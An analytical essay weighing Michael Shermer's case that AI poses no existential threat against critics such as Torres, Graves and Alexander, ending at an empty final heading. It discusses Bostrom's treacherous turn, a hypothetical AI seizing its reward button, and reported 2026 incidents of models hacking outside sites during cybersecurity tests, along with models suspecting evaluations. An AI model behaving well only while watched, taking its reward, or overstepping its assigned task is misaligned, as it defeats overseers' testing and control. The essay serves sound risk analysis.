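# Michael Shermer's case that artificial intelligence is not an existential threat

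## What Shermer wrote and what he was answering

Michael Shermer is the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine and hosts the podcast *The Michael Shermer Show*. He wrote a monthly column for *Scientific American* for 18 years, and his books include *Why People Believe Weird Things* and *The Moral Arc*.

Since 2015, Shermer has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) does not threaten humanity's existence. He credits much of the argument to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the engineering professor Alan Winfield, the science writer Michael Chorost and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. His texts are therefore a handy collection of common reasons for staying calm about AI. They are short pieces for general readers, written in answer to a position that its defenders have set out in books.

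### The position he opposes

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or, in Nick Bostrom's words, “permanently and drastically destroy” the potential of intelligent life from Earth. This definition follows Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is Shermer's main target. It includes disasters that humanity would survive with no hope of recovery.

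A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected it to be the most important invention ever made, because it would do scientific research better than people can.

Bostrom's best-known explanation of why such a machine would harm people is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would not need to feel anything about people to turn them into paperclips along with all other available matter. It starts with the raw materials its makers supplied. When those run out, it uses whatever atoms are within reach, then the rest of the Earth, then “increasing portions of space”.

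The fault in that machine is misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or users intended. Émile P. Torres (2017) gives an example in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible may deliver its passenger covered in vomit and in legal trouble over the pedestrians, because nobody told it to consider the passenger's comfort or the pedestrians' safety. The damage grows with the power of the system. Torres points out that builders with bulldozers will destroy an ant colony to make way for a suburb even though they have nothing against ants.

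Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough. This is his answer to the objection that people would notice a dangerous AI and switch it off. If such a turn can happen, good behaviour during testing is poor evidence of good goals, because an AI with bad goals would behave well too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different answer, based on how fast a machine could think. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) held that physics permits a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a brain would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds of outside time and a millennium in between eight and nine hours. By the same arithmetic, Torres calculates that a doctorate,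 which takes a human student more than eight years, would take it less than five minutes. Yudkowsky thinks that by the time a person decided to act against such a machine, it would be too late.

The calculation concerns only speed. It doesn't include when such a fast mind might be built or how likely anyone is to build it, and a mind could be very fast without being very clever. Shermer could have objected on these grounds, but he repeats the calculation in 2017 and again in 2024 without disputing it, and remarks that nobody can even conceive how much smarter than a human such a computer would be. He disagrees about the years before such a computer exists.

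### Four texts, 2012 to 2017

Shermer's earliest text on the subject addresses hopes for AI and hardly mentions its dangers. In October 2011 he attended the Singularity Summit in New York, a meeting of people who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence and transform life soon afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that this would happen in 2045. In his January 2012 *Scientific American* column, *In the Year 9595*, Shermer (2012) replied that AI to match human intelligence was “centuries away”. He argued that prophets tend to predict great events within their own lifetimes, and that neuroscientists could not yet explain how a roundworm thinks, let alone a person.

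The column contains an anecdote that Shermer kept using. Watson, an IBM computer, had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier in 2011, and Shermer liked to ask whether Watson knew that it had won. David Ferrucci, who led the team that built it, surprised him by saying yes: “Because I told it that it won.” When Shermer tells the story again in 2024, he leaves out Ferrucci's answer and says that Watson “didn't even know it was playing a game”.

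Shermer's argument about danger begins in January 2015 with a short essay called "Think Protopia, Not Utopia or Dystopia". It was one of 186 responses to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the annual question that the literary agent John Brockman put to scientists and writers. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Pinker also responded, and Shermer has quoted Pinker's answer ever since. Protopia is Kelly's word for a world that gets slightly better each year without becoming perfect. According to the Long Now Foundation's *edge question 02015* (2015), Shermer's main claim was that attributing utopian goodness or dystopian evil to an AI is a fallacy, because these are emotional states that nobody can program.

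By then the fear had famous spokesmen. During 2014 Elon Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, opened with both of them, added a similar warning from Bill Gates, and then gave four numbered reasons for doubt. The column came out in March 2017 and is online as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. The reasons are these:

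1. Every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events, and a break at any link prevents the disaster.
2. AI has developed much more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks at each stage.
3. The scenarios often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence, and so give machines a human male's appetite for domination.
4. A computer that “wants” something must have emotions, and it would then live in a world where people can punish it.

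Shermer ended by saying that no prophecy of apocalypse has ever come true and that people have plenty of time to install fail-safe systems. This conclusion is milder than it first looks, because by asking for fail-safes he grants that there is something to guard against, and the online title qualifies his claim with the word “Yet.”

The longest of the 2017 texts appeared in a special section on the dangers of AI in Skeptic's *Volume 22 Number 2*, alongside pieces by Matthew Graves and Peter Kassan. Graves took the opposite side in *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, starting from the idea that if there is nothing magical about brains, people can imagine eventually building machines with all the same abilities. Kassan's piece was titled “Artificial Intelligence: Simulation, Not Synthesis”. The contents page lists Shermer's piece as “Is Artificial Intelligence an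 Existential Threat?”, while the digital edition on Pocketmags titles it *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*.

That article opens with a list of things that people have called existential threats, including nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes, ISIS, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Shermer uses the term loosely, to cover threats to a country or a civilization as well as to the species. The fall of one country would not meet Bostrom's definition. He then sorts opinion on AI into three camps. Utopians such as Kurzweil expect limitless prosperity and the end of death. Dystopians expect AI to destroy humanity, either inadvertently because it is amoral or on purpose because it is malevolent. The third camp, which he says includes most AI scientists, works on making machines a little smarter and lives a little better.

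Only the opening is free to read, but Torres quotes several of the later passages, which contain Shermer's main argument. In them, Shermer writes that calling a superintelligence “evil” means attributing to it acquisitiveness, vengeance and other traits that no programmer would bother to include. He adds that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, and that progress in AI is incremental, with “time enough to see” trouble coming.

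Torres's reply, from October 24, 2017, objects to nearly all of this, including the sorting of writers into camps. Kurzweil, the model utopian, has also voiced serious concern about the existential risk. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the supposed dystopians, have all described how a superintelligence with the right values could make the world far better. Torres is right that the sorting misleads. These writers expect very good or very bad results depending on whether somebody solves the alignment problem first, and sorting people into optimists and pessimists leaves no place for a conditional forecast. It also makes the middle position look like the sensible one before anyone has argued for it.

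### The 2024 essay and after

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the question. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. That same month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Shermer responded with *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which Skeptic published online on July 26, 2024. It reuses whole paragraphs from the 2017 article and gives seven reasons, compared with four in the 2017 column.

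Four of the seven reasons concern what an AI would want. Shermer holds that emotions are evolved shortcuts that a machine doesn't need, and that without evolved drives an AI would probably never think of attacking people. He adds that an AI able to want things would also have to learn right from wrong, and that moral emotions would bring cooperation and even altruism. The fifth reason is that people would see a dangerous AI coming and stop it. The sixth, which he takes from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that the scenario is self-refuting because it needs humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and stupid enough to give it control without testing it. The seventh is that nothing like either the utopia or the dystopia has ever happened, and that even fast-moving technologies have left room for ethical deliberation. The chain of events that headed the list in 2017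 now comes at the end, as support for the seventh reason.

The 2017 title says that AI “is not” an existential threat, while the corresponding 2024 heading says “very likely not”. Torres had objected to the flat denial, writing that “no one can make such a strong statement”. Shermer does not mention Torres, so it is unclear whether the objection had any effect. His position may have changed less than the two headings suggest. The 2017 title overstated his argument, since he was already quoting Winfield's verdict that the risk, “while not impossible, is improbable”, which is also the 2024 position.

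Shermer did drop one of his targets, the malevolent machines that made up half of the dystopian camp in 2017. He now calls them “the Hollywood version” and tells readers to forget them. His remaining target is the amoral AI that destroys people inadvertently, which is much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about.

In his 2024 essay for Skeptic, Shermer also grants that AI “is not risk-free” and asks for “measured caution” in place of apocalyptic rhetoric. To that end he recommends a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They name four risks: malicious use, a race between companies or nations, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and rogue AIs. Under the last heading, they describe systems whose goals drift, which may find it rational to seek power, and which might deceive people about being under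 control. Shermer quotes this passage in full, writes “Nevertheless”, and goes on to the seven reasons. Several of these amount to denying that such systems could arise, but he never says which part of the description he rejects.

Shermer's caution is also inconsistent. When he retells the escape scenario from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, in which a superintelligence hides copies of itself across the internet and seizes the power grid, he adds the aside “Cue dark music”. He rejects the precautionary principle, partly because a pause in research would delay life-saving drugs. The essay's last line calls for unleashing the power of AI.

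In 2026 Shermer returned to the questions of 2015 and 2017 on his podcast. In the August 4 episode, *Are We Building a God?* (Shermer, 2026), he pressed Robert Wright, who had written a new book on AI called *The God Test*, on why a superintelligence would ever seek power and whether human extinction was a realistic possibility. In the November 27 episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he and Pinker discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the precise-sounding estimates of the odds of extinction come from.

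### The case as three claims

Across all these texts, Shermer makes three main claims. The first is that the drives that would make an AI dangerous are products of evolution, and machines lack them unless somebody puts them in. The second is that AI improves in small steps, so people will have time to notice a problem and correct it. The third is that a catastrophe is unlikely because too many things would have to go wrong together, and past predictions of doom have repeatedly failed.

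The claims partly depend on one another. If the first is true, the other two are hardly needed. But Shermer writes in 2024 that even if an unforeseen motive “somehow began to emerge”, people would have time to reprogram the machine, so he falls back on the claim about pace in case he is wrong about motives. The last link in Winfield's chain is that people fail to pull the plug, which is unlikely only if they see the danger in time and the machine does not resist.

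## Whether an AI needs evolved motives to be dangerous

Shermer's claim about motives starts from an account of what emotions are for. In his 2024 essay for Skeptic, he describes them as shortcuts. A human brain can hold only as many neurons as fit in a skull that has to pass through the pelvis at birth, and an animal that stops to compute the odds of every danger may die before it finishes. Natural selection supplied quick substitutes. Anger makes an animal strike back, fear makes it pull away, and disgust makes it expel what would harm it. From there the argument takes four steps:

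1. The urge to dominate others is one of these evolved drives and no part of intelligence as such.
2. An AI has no evolutionary past, and it has no need of emotional shortcuts.
3. Nobody has a reason to program such drives in, apart from people such as terrorists, and Shermer counts that as a problem of human nature.
4. So an AI will not want to dominate people, and attacking them will probably never occur to it.

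The first step of the argument comes from Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that dystopian forecasts project “a parochial alpha-male psychology” onto intelligence. He suggested that an AI might instead develop “along female lines” and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* also quotes him as saying that despots and serial killers come from natural selection acting on the brain circuits of one species of primate, and are “not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems”.

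It is hard to dispute that a domineering AI is not inevitable, but Shermer needs a stronger claim, because something can be likely without being inevitable. He calls Pinker's peaceful AI “equally possible”, which, taken literally, would make a domineering one just as likely. He can't mean that, because he says in his next sentence that attacking people will likely never occur to an AI. His only argument for this stronger claim is that an AI lacks evolved drives.

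The four steps also deal only with an AI that wants to rule. To exclude other dangers, Shermer needs a broader claim, and he takes one from Michael Chorost, who says that an AI without feelings is “unable to want to do anything at all”. If an AI acquires feelings, Chorost expects people's rewards and punishments to teach it right from wrong. On this argument, people are safe either way. The argument fails if an AI can do serious harm without feelings, or if it can have wants without acquiring morals.

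### If the AI has no feelings

Torres calls Chorost's claim "perhaps the most egregious error" in Shermer's 2017 article. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle will wreck a city without feeling anything. A word processor doesn't need emotions to correct spelling, nor does a heat-seeking missile need them to hit its target. Torres takes the missile example from the existential-risk scholar Olle Häggström.

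The missile is a better example than the bulldozer, because a runaway bulldozer has no goal and people can get out of its way. When an aircraft turns, the missile turns after it. Its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it changes what it does so as to reach a particular result, but nobody supposes that it feels any desire to hit the aircraft. The builders who destroy an ant colony, in Torres's other example, do have feelings, but they bear the ants no malice. The kind of harm that Torres has in mind therefore requires goal-directed behaviour, but neither feeling nor malice.

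Chorost's claim that a machine without feelings can't want anything sounds plausible because "want" can mean either feeling a desire or steering towards a result. A machine that feels no desire can still be dangerous, because it can steer towards a harmful result, as a guided missile does. Chorost could answer that engineers choose a missile's one target in advance, while a general intelligence has to choose among many aims and may need something like feelings to do so. That is possible, but it would need an argument, and Shermer doesn't offer one.

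Shermer accuses his opponents of anthropomorphism, which is attributing human mental traits to something that may not have them. Torres replies that writers on AI safety warn against exactly this, and that one of the main reasons they worry is that an AI would be unlike people. Graves adds in his Skeptic article that a machine without human aggression will probably also lack empathy, fairness and respect. Evolution gave people their restraints along with their urges. An AI that inherits neither has only the goals it ends up with, so whether it is dangerous depends largely on what those goals are.

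Graves also explains how a harmless-looking goal could lead to damage. His example is a machine that has to put one strawberry on a plate and then stop, without having a big effect on the world. Suppose it chooses plans by expected utility, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, which adds up the values of a plan's possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a strawberry on the plate has the value 1 and every other result has the value 0, a plan's expected utility is *p*, the probability that the strawberry ends up on the plate.

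To use illustrative numbers, putting it there and stopping might give *p* = 0.99, since the machine's camera could be faulty. Checking with another camera might give 0.999, and seizing the world's computers to simulate every way the machine could be mistaken might give 0.99999. The gains get smaller, but nothing in the goal counts against the extravagant plan, so the machine ranks it highest. The computers have become an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps to reach another goal. They would help with almost any other ambitious goal too, so Graves expects very capable machines with very different aims to compete with people for the same limited resources.

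The obvious fix is to penalize the machine for side effects. If the penalty for seizing the computers is *c*, the machine seizes them only when the gain in probability, here 0.00999, is larger than *c*. But someone has to define which side effects count and how much, which Graves reports is very difficult. Another fix is a "satisficer", a machine that stops searching once it finds a plan that is good enough, but one such plan is to write and run a second program that maximizes without limit.

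The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear that real AI systems choose this way. Today's language models have no table of values to look up before acting. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) attacks the general thesis behind the strawberry example, that AIs with almost any goal will tend to seek power and resources. Arepo finds the thesis too unclear to yield real predictions and, on its best reading, a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo disclaims expertise, but the complaint is fair, because Graves derives the behaviour from a model of choice, and people have to look at actual systems to find out how well that model fits.

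Shermer's argument still fails. In 2024 he granted that the AI his opponents fear is amoral and would destroy people inadvertently. His points about anger, fear and alpha males don't apply to that AI, because the strawberry machine has no emotions. Only Chorost's claim about wanting applies to it, and that claim depends on the double meaning of "want". Shermer would have done better to argue that nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes so single-mindedly.

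### If the AI has feelings

Chorost expects an AI that wants things to develop “a human-like moral sense”, because it will have to bargain with people for goods and they will resist when it behaves badly. He thinks that by the time it can imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it will know that this would be wrong. Shermer adds the philosopher Peter Singer's metaphor of the “escalator of reason”. Reasoning “seeks universal application”, in the words Shermer quotes, so a creature that starts to reason can end up concerned about harm to others. Shermer also asks why an AI's moral emotions, if it had any, would not include cooperativeness and altruism.

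According to Graves, agents with ambitious goals come into conflict over resources unless they value each other's welfare enough to want to help, or are close enough in capability that they gain more by trade than by force. Chorost's AI bargains because it lives "in a human-dominated economy". A superintelligence is by definition far more capable than any human, so it might not live in one for long. Once it can gain more by force than by trade, self-interest no longer gives it a reason to bargain, and people's safety depends on whether it cares about them. Until then, an AI that cooperated only out of self-interest would behave as well as one that cared.

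James Barrat, whom Shermer quotes at length, compares people with field mice. People are far more intelligent than mice and don't hate them, but they plow up their dens without consulting them. The comparison is also awkward for the escalator of reason, because farmers still do this after philosophers have argued about ethics for more than 2,500 years. Singer, who is best known for defending animals, would probably agree. Reasoning has widened people's sympathies, but slowly, and least of all towards creatures with no power to object.

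Shermer's borrowed arguments are also hard to reconcile, because he can't comfortably claim both that intelligence brings no particular goals and that it leads its possessor towards morality. In the answer Shermer cited in 2017, Pinker states that goals “are extraneous to the intelligence itself”, meaning that a clever machine need not be power-hungry. By the same reasoning, it need not be kind, and it may never acquire a concern for others that it did not start with, however well it reasons. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer depends on much the same idea.

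That leaves reward and punishment. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI, already rewards a system for some results and not for others. Graves sees two problems with relying on it to teach values. In a hypothetical case, a trainer presses a button to reward good behaviour, hoping the machine will learn to satisfy people, but it learns to get the button pressed instead. While the machine is weak, it does this by cooperating. If it becomes strong enough to take the button, it can press the button itself.

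The other problem is that examples never fully determine a rule. A system trained only on photographs of cats has no basis for deciding whether a cartoon cat counts, because the photographs fit either answer. Likewise, good behaviour in every situation the trainers thought of is compatible with many different rules for the situations they didn't think of. Children learn morals from limited examples, but Graves points out that evolution shaped humans to cooperate in tribes, so experience with children may make the job look easier than it is. Shermer and Chorost are themselves treating the machine as a person when they expect it to learn morals as a child does.

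### Drives that nobody programmed

Shermer says that no programmer would bother to include dangerous drives, which assumes that somebody writes an AI's motives by hand. Developers don't build current systems that way. On Shermer's podcast in August 2026, Robert Wright argued that deep learning, the method behind these systems, resembles evolution in an important sense. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its results, and this produces solutions that nobody wrote down. Wright thinks that training has sometimes re-created mental functions that natural selection built into human brains.

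Training only partly resembles natural selection. Natural selection keeps whatever helps an organism leave descendants, whereas training keeps whatever raises a score. A neural network has never had to fight a rival for a mate, so Shermer may well be right that it has no special reason to develop the psychology of an alpha male. But his argument also depends on the claim that an AI, lacking an evolutionary past, has only the drives somebody deliberately gave it. If training can produce drives by itself, the most likely ones concern the score.

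The machine with the reward button would have a drive that nobody programmed into it, because rewards would train it to get the button pressed. Graves's example is a thought experiment, so it shows only that such a drive is possible. But Shermer's argument rules out unprogrammed drives, and he gives no reason why training could not produce one.

Even if training gives AIs motives that people did not intend, the result need not be fatal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The paper responds to a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This is a better reason for calm than Shermer's because it holds even if AIs turn out to have strange goals of their own.

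In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the blogger Sam (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted their best models had hacked outside sites on several occasions during internal cybersecurity tests.

Observers disagree about what such incidents mean. In Sam's account, either the companies ran their tests with slapdash network security or their models were close to escaping their control. Sam says the companies broadly take the second view and have called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as evidence that the real danger is mundane. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) shared on Mastodon, a critic of the industry asked whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly rather than analysing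 its ethics.

The critic is right about responsibility. People set up those tests and had the job of containing them, and calling the models rogue can distract from that. But the models resemble Torres's missile more than a collapsing bridge, because hacking a site takes a series of steps that lead to a target. The incidents are good evidence against Chorost's claim because the break-ins were goal-directed and can be explained without supposing that the models felt anger, ambition or anything else.

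These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. People had assigned the models cybersecurity work, and the models hacked sites outside the test. Overstepping an assigned task does not show that an AI would gather resources for its own purposes, much less that it could use them to kill everyone.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence and power

Pinker's claim, which Shermer borrowed, came under new scrutiny in autumn 2026. On September 20, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered on October 6, and Pinker replied at much greater length on November 23. Shermer released his podcast episode with Pinker four days later. The arguments in the letters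 are Pinker's own, and Shermer's essays draw on Pinker's older texts.

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He adds that such a system, however clever, has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

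In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. He points out that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists find this in humans, and researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

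The track record also supports Alexander. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by Alexander's account an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that this will happen just below human ability. Pinker is right that a machine can't deduce everything by reasoning alone. That limits what an AI can know at a given moment, but the AI could still know more than people do.

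Showing that machines will become more intelligent doesn't show that they will want power, however, and Pinker's argument is stronger on this point. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a passage in which he says that people confuse intelligence with the will to power because the two happen to come bundled in *Homo sapiens*. This refutes the inference that an AI will seek power simply because it is intelligent, but Alexander's side doesn't have to make that inference. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of “AI 2027”, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans because they have become “too much of an impediment”. The AI in that story could act this way without any alpha-male psychology.

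So the dispute is about which goals an AI will have and whether it will still need people. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, summarizes both men's positions. Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. Pinker sees a safeguard in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce, but Alexander expects people to hand over control of these. Pinker's point is the best available support for Chorost's idea about bargaining, because an AI has a reason to keep people alive, whatever it feels about them, but only while it depends on them.

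Robbins's Rand mostly sides with Pinker and insists that the machine wants nothing, since “It was built to please.” Graves's button makes that less reassuring, because a machine trained to please people may learn only to collect the reward.

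## Whether gradual progress leaves time for safeguards

Shermer's claim about pace starts from protopia, the slowly improving world that Kevin Kelly named in 2011. In *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly writes that such a world is hard to picture because it keeps producing new problems along with new benefits. In a fuller essay, he suggests improvement of 1% or 2% a year, which people notice only when they look back, with gains that compound over time. If such improvement could be measured, a world that improved by 1% a year would be about 2.7 times as good after a century, and one that improved by 2% about 7.2 times as good.

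In his 2024 essay for Skeptic, Shermer uses cars as an example of gradual progress. He tells readers to stop asking where the flying cars are and to look at what manufacturers have added to ordinary ones since the 1950s. He lists more than two dozen additions, including seat belts, anti-lock brakes, air bags, rearview cameras and, eventually, full self-driving. He expects AI to improve in the same way.

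Much of that list is safety equipment, which engineers developed partly by studying crashes. A crash kills a few people and leaves everyone else alive to improve the next model, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Kelly allows for this, writing that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted", and gives an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war as examples of interruptions. Protopia therefore describes how the world improves as long as no catastrophe stops it, so it can't be evidence that AI will not be that catastrophe. Kelly expects AI to bring "the greatest problems we have ever had".

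Shermer therefore needs a more specific argument about AI. His argument has three premises: AI advances in small steps, small steps give people visible warning, and people will act on the warning in time.

### How small the steps are

Torres replies that the history of most technologies is irrelevant here because AIs, unlike cars, can create better versions of themselves. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each AI helps to build a better one. Torres thinks it could make intelligence grow exponentially, but says nobody really knows how probable that is.

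Whether such a loop runs away depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to build a better AI, and each new AI doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and the total stays under 24 months however many improvements there are. But if each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra work, and each one still takes 12 months. Torres is right that AI differs from cars, but that difference alone doesn't make the loop run away.

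In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kelly gave a reason to expect the slower result. He argued, much as Pinker does, that no intelligence can skip the experiments. This still seems right, although AI researchers run their experiments on computers, without waiting for cells to grow. Kelly also wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, "or even every 10 years", and that claim has held up poorly.

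In 2012, Shermer put human-level AI centuries away and joked that the singularity was ten years off and always would be. In his 2017 column for Scientific American, he wrote that AI had developed "much slower than predicted", and quoted the Baidu executive Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The 2017 remark was a fair description of the past, since AI researchers had been promising too much for decades, but it did not anticipate the faster progress that followed.

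Forecasters have since made the opposite mistake. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
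| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 (Navier–Stokes) |

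Todd had expected more progress than most people did on both tests. One of his mistakes was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. On a steady exponential curve, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. People who watch such a curve for signs of trouble will see very little for a long time.

Shermer's estimate of "centuries" hasn't strictly been proven wrong, because no AI yet matches people at everything. But AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the kind of problem that the typical researcher didn't expect it to solve until the 2050s, and Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. It is hard to see what would still support Shermer's estimate.

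AI has also begun to help improve AI, whereas Torres said cars can't improve themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how much of its own research its coding agents (programs that write and run code by themselves) could do without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central".

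By one measure, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as they did before. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity itself went from falling by 2% a year to falling by 14% a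 year.

Fast progress can still be continuous, however, and there are ordinary explanations for the bend. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, two years of human research produced results at once, and the steep stretch may not last. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on December 5 that two general indexes of capability show no break to match the one in perplexity. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (2024, ongoing), breaks one of these indexes down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but each company's pace was roughly steady before and after its change.

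That is good evidence for Shermer's premise about small steps. No model has jumped from harmless to unstoppable overnight. But he infers from small steps that people will have time to respond, and small steps can come quickly. Let *W* be the level of capability at which a danger becomes visible, *D* the level at which it is too late to respond, and *r* the yearly rate of progress. The time available is (*D* − *W*) / *r*. If *r* becomes seven times larger, a margin of seven years shrinks to one, even though progress is still continuous. Nobody knows *W* or *D* for AI, and perplexity doesn't measure danger, so the formula can't give dates. It does show that progress can be incremental without being slow, and Shermer treats evidence that it is incremental as evidence that it is slow.

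### What a warning would look like

Shermer writes that Bostrom's treacherous turn "will come with road signs", leaving people time to intervene. But road signs warn of hazards that somebody has already found. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so people would have to recognize the signs of a treacherous turn without having seen one.

The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were a very clear warning, and the companies disclosed them. Shermer can fairly count this in his favour. It is harder to know what to conclude when a test finds nothing wrong.

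Matthew Graves argues in a 2017 article for Skeptic that safety measures designed for weak systems are "likely to break down" on much stronger ones, just as measures for aircraft may not work for spacecraft. He thinks some gains in ability are differences in kind, such as the difference between a system that can model its operators' intentions and one that can't.

That ability makes passing a test weaker evidence that a model has good goals. Suppose that one model in ten has bad goals, that models with good goals always pass a certain test, and that a weak model with bad goals fails it nine times in ten. When a weak model passes, the chance that it has bad goals drops from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that a stronger model usually works out what the testers are looking for, so that a bad one fails only one time in twenty. When that model passes, the chance that it has bad goals is still about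 9.5%, so the testers have learned almost nothing, even though they see the same result as before.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers can therefore no longer count on a model not suspecting a test. The figure isn't evidence of bad goals, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

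Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Pretraining loss, the usual name for the log-perplexity figure, is an incomplete measure of capability too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

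The public may also not see the most important evidence. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations, the people best placed to judge it, were unsure what to make of it.

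### Whether people would act in time

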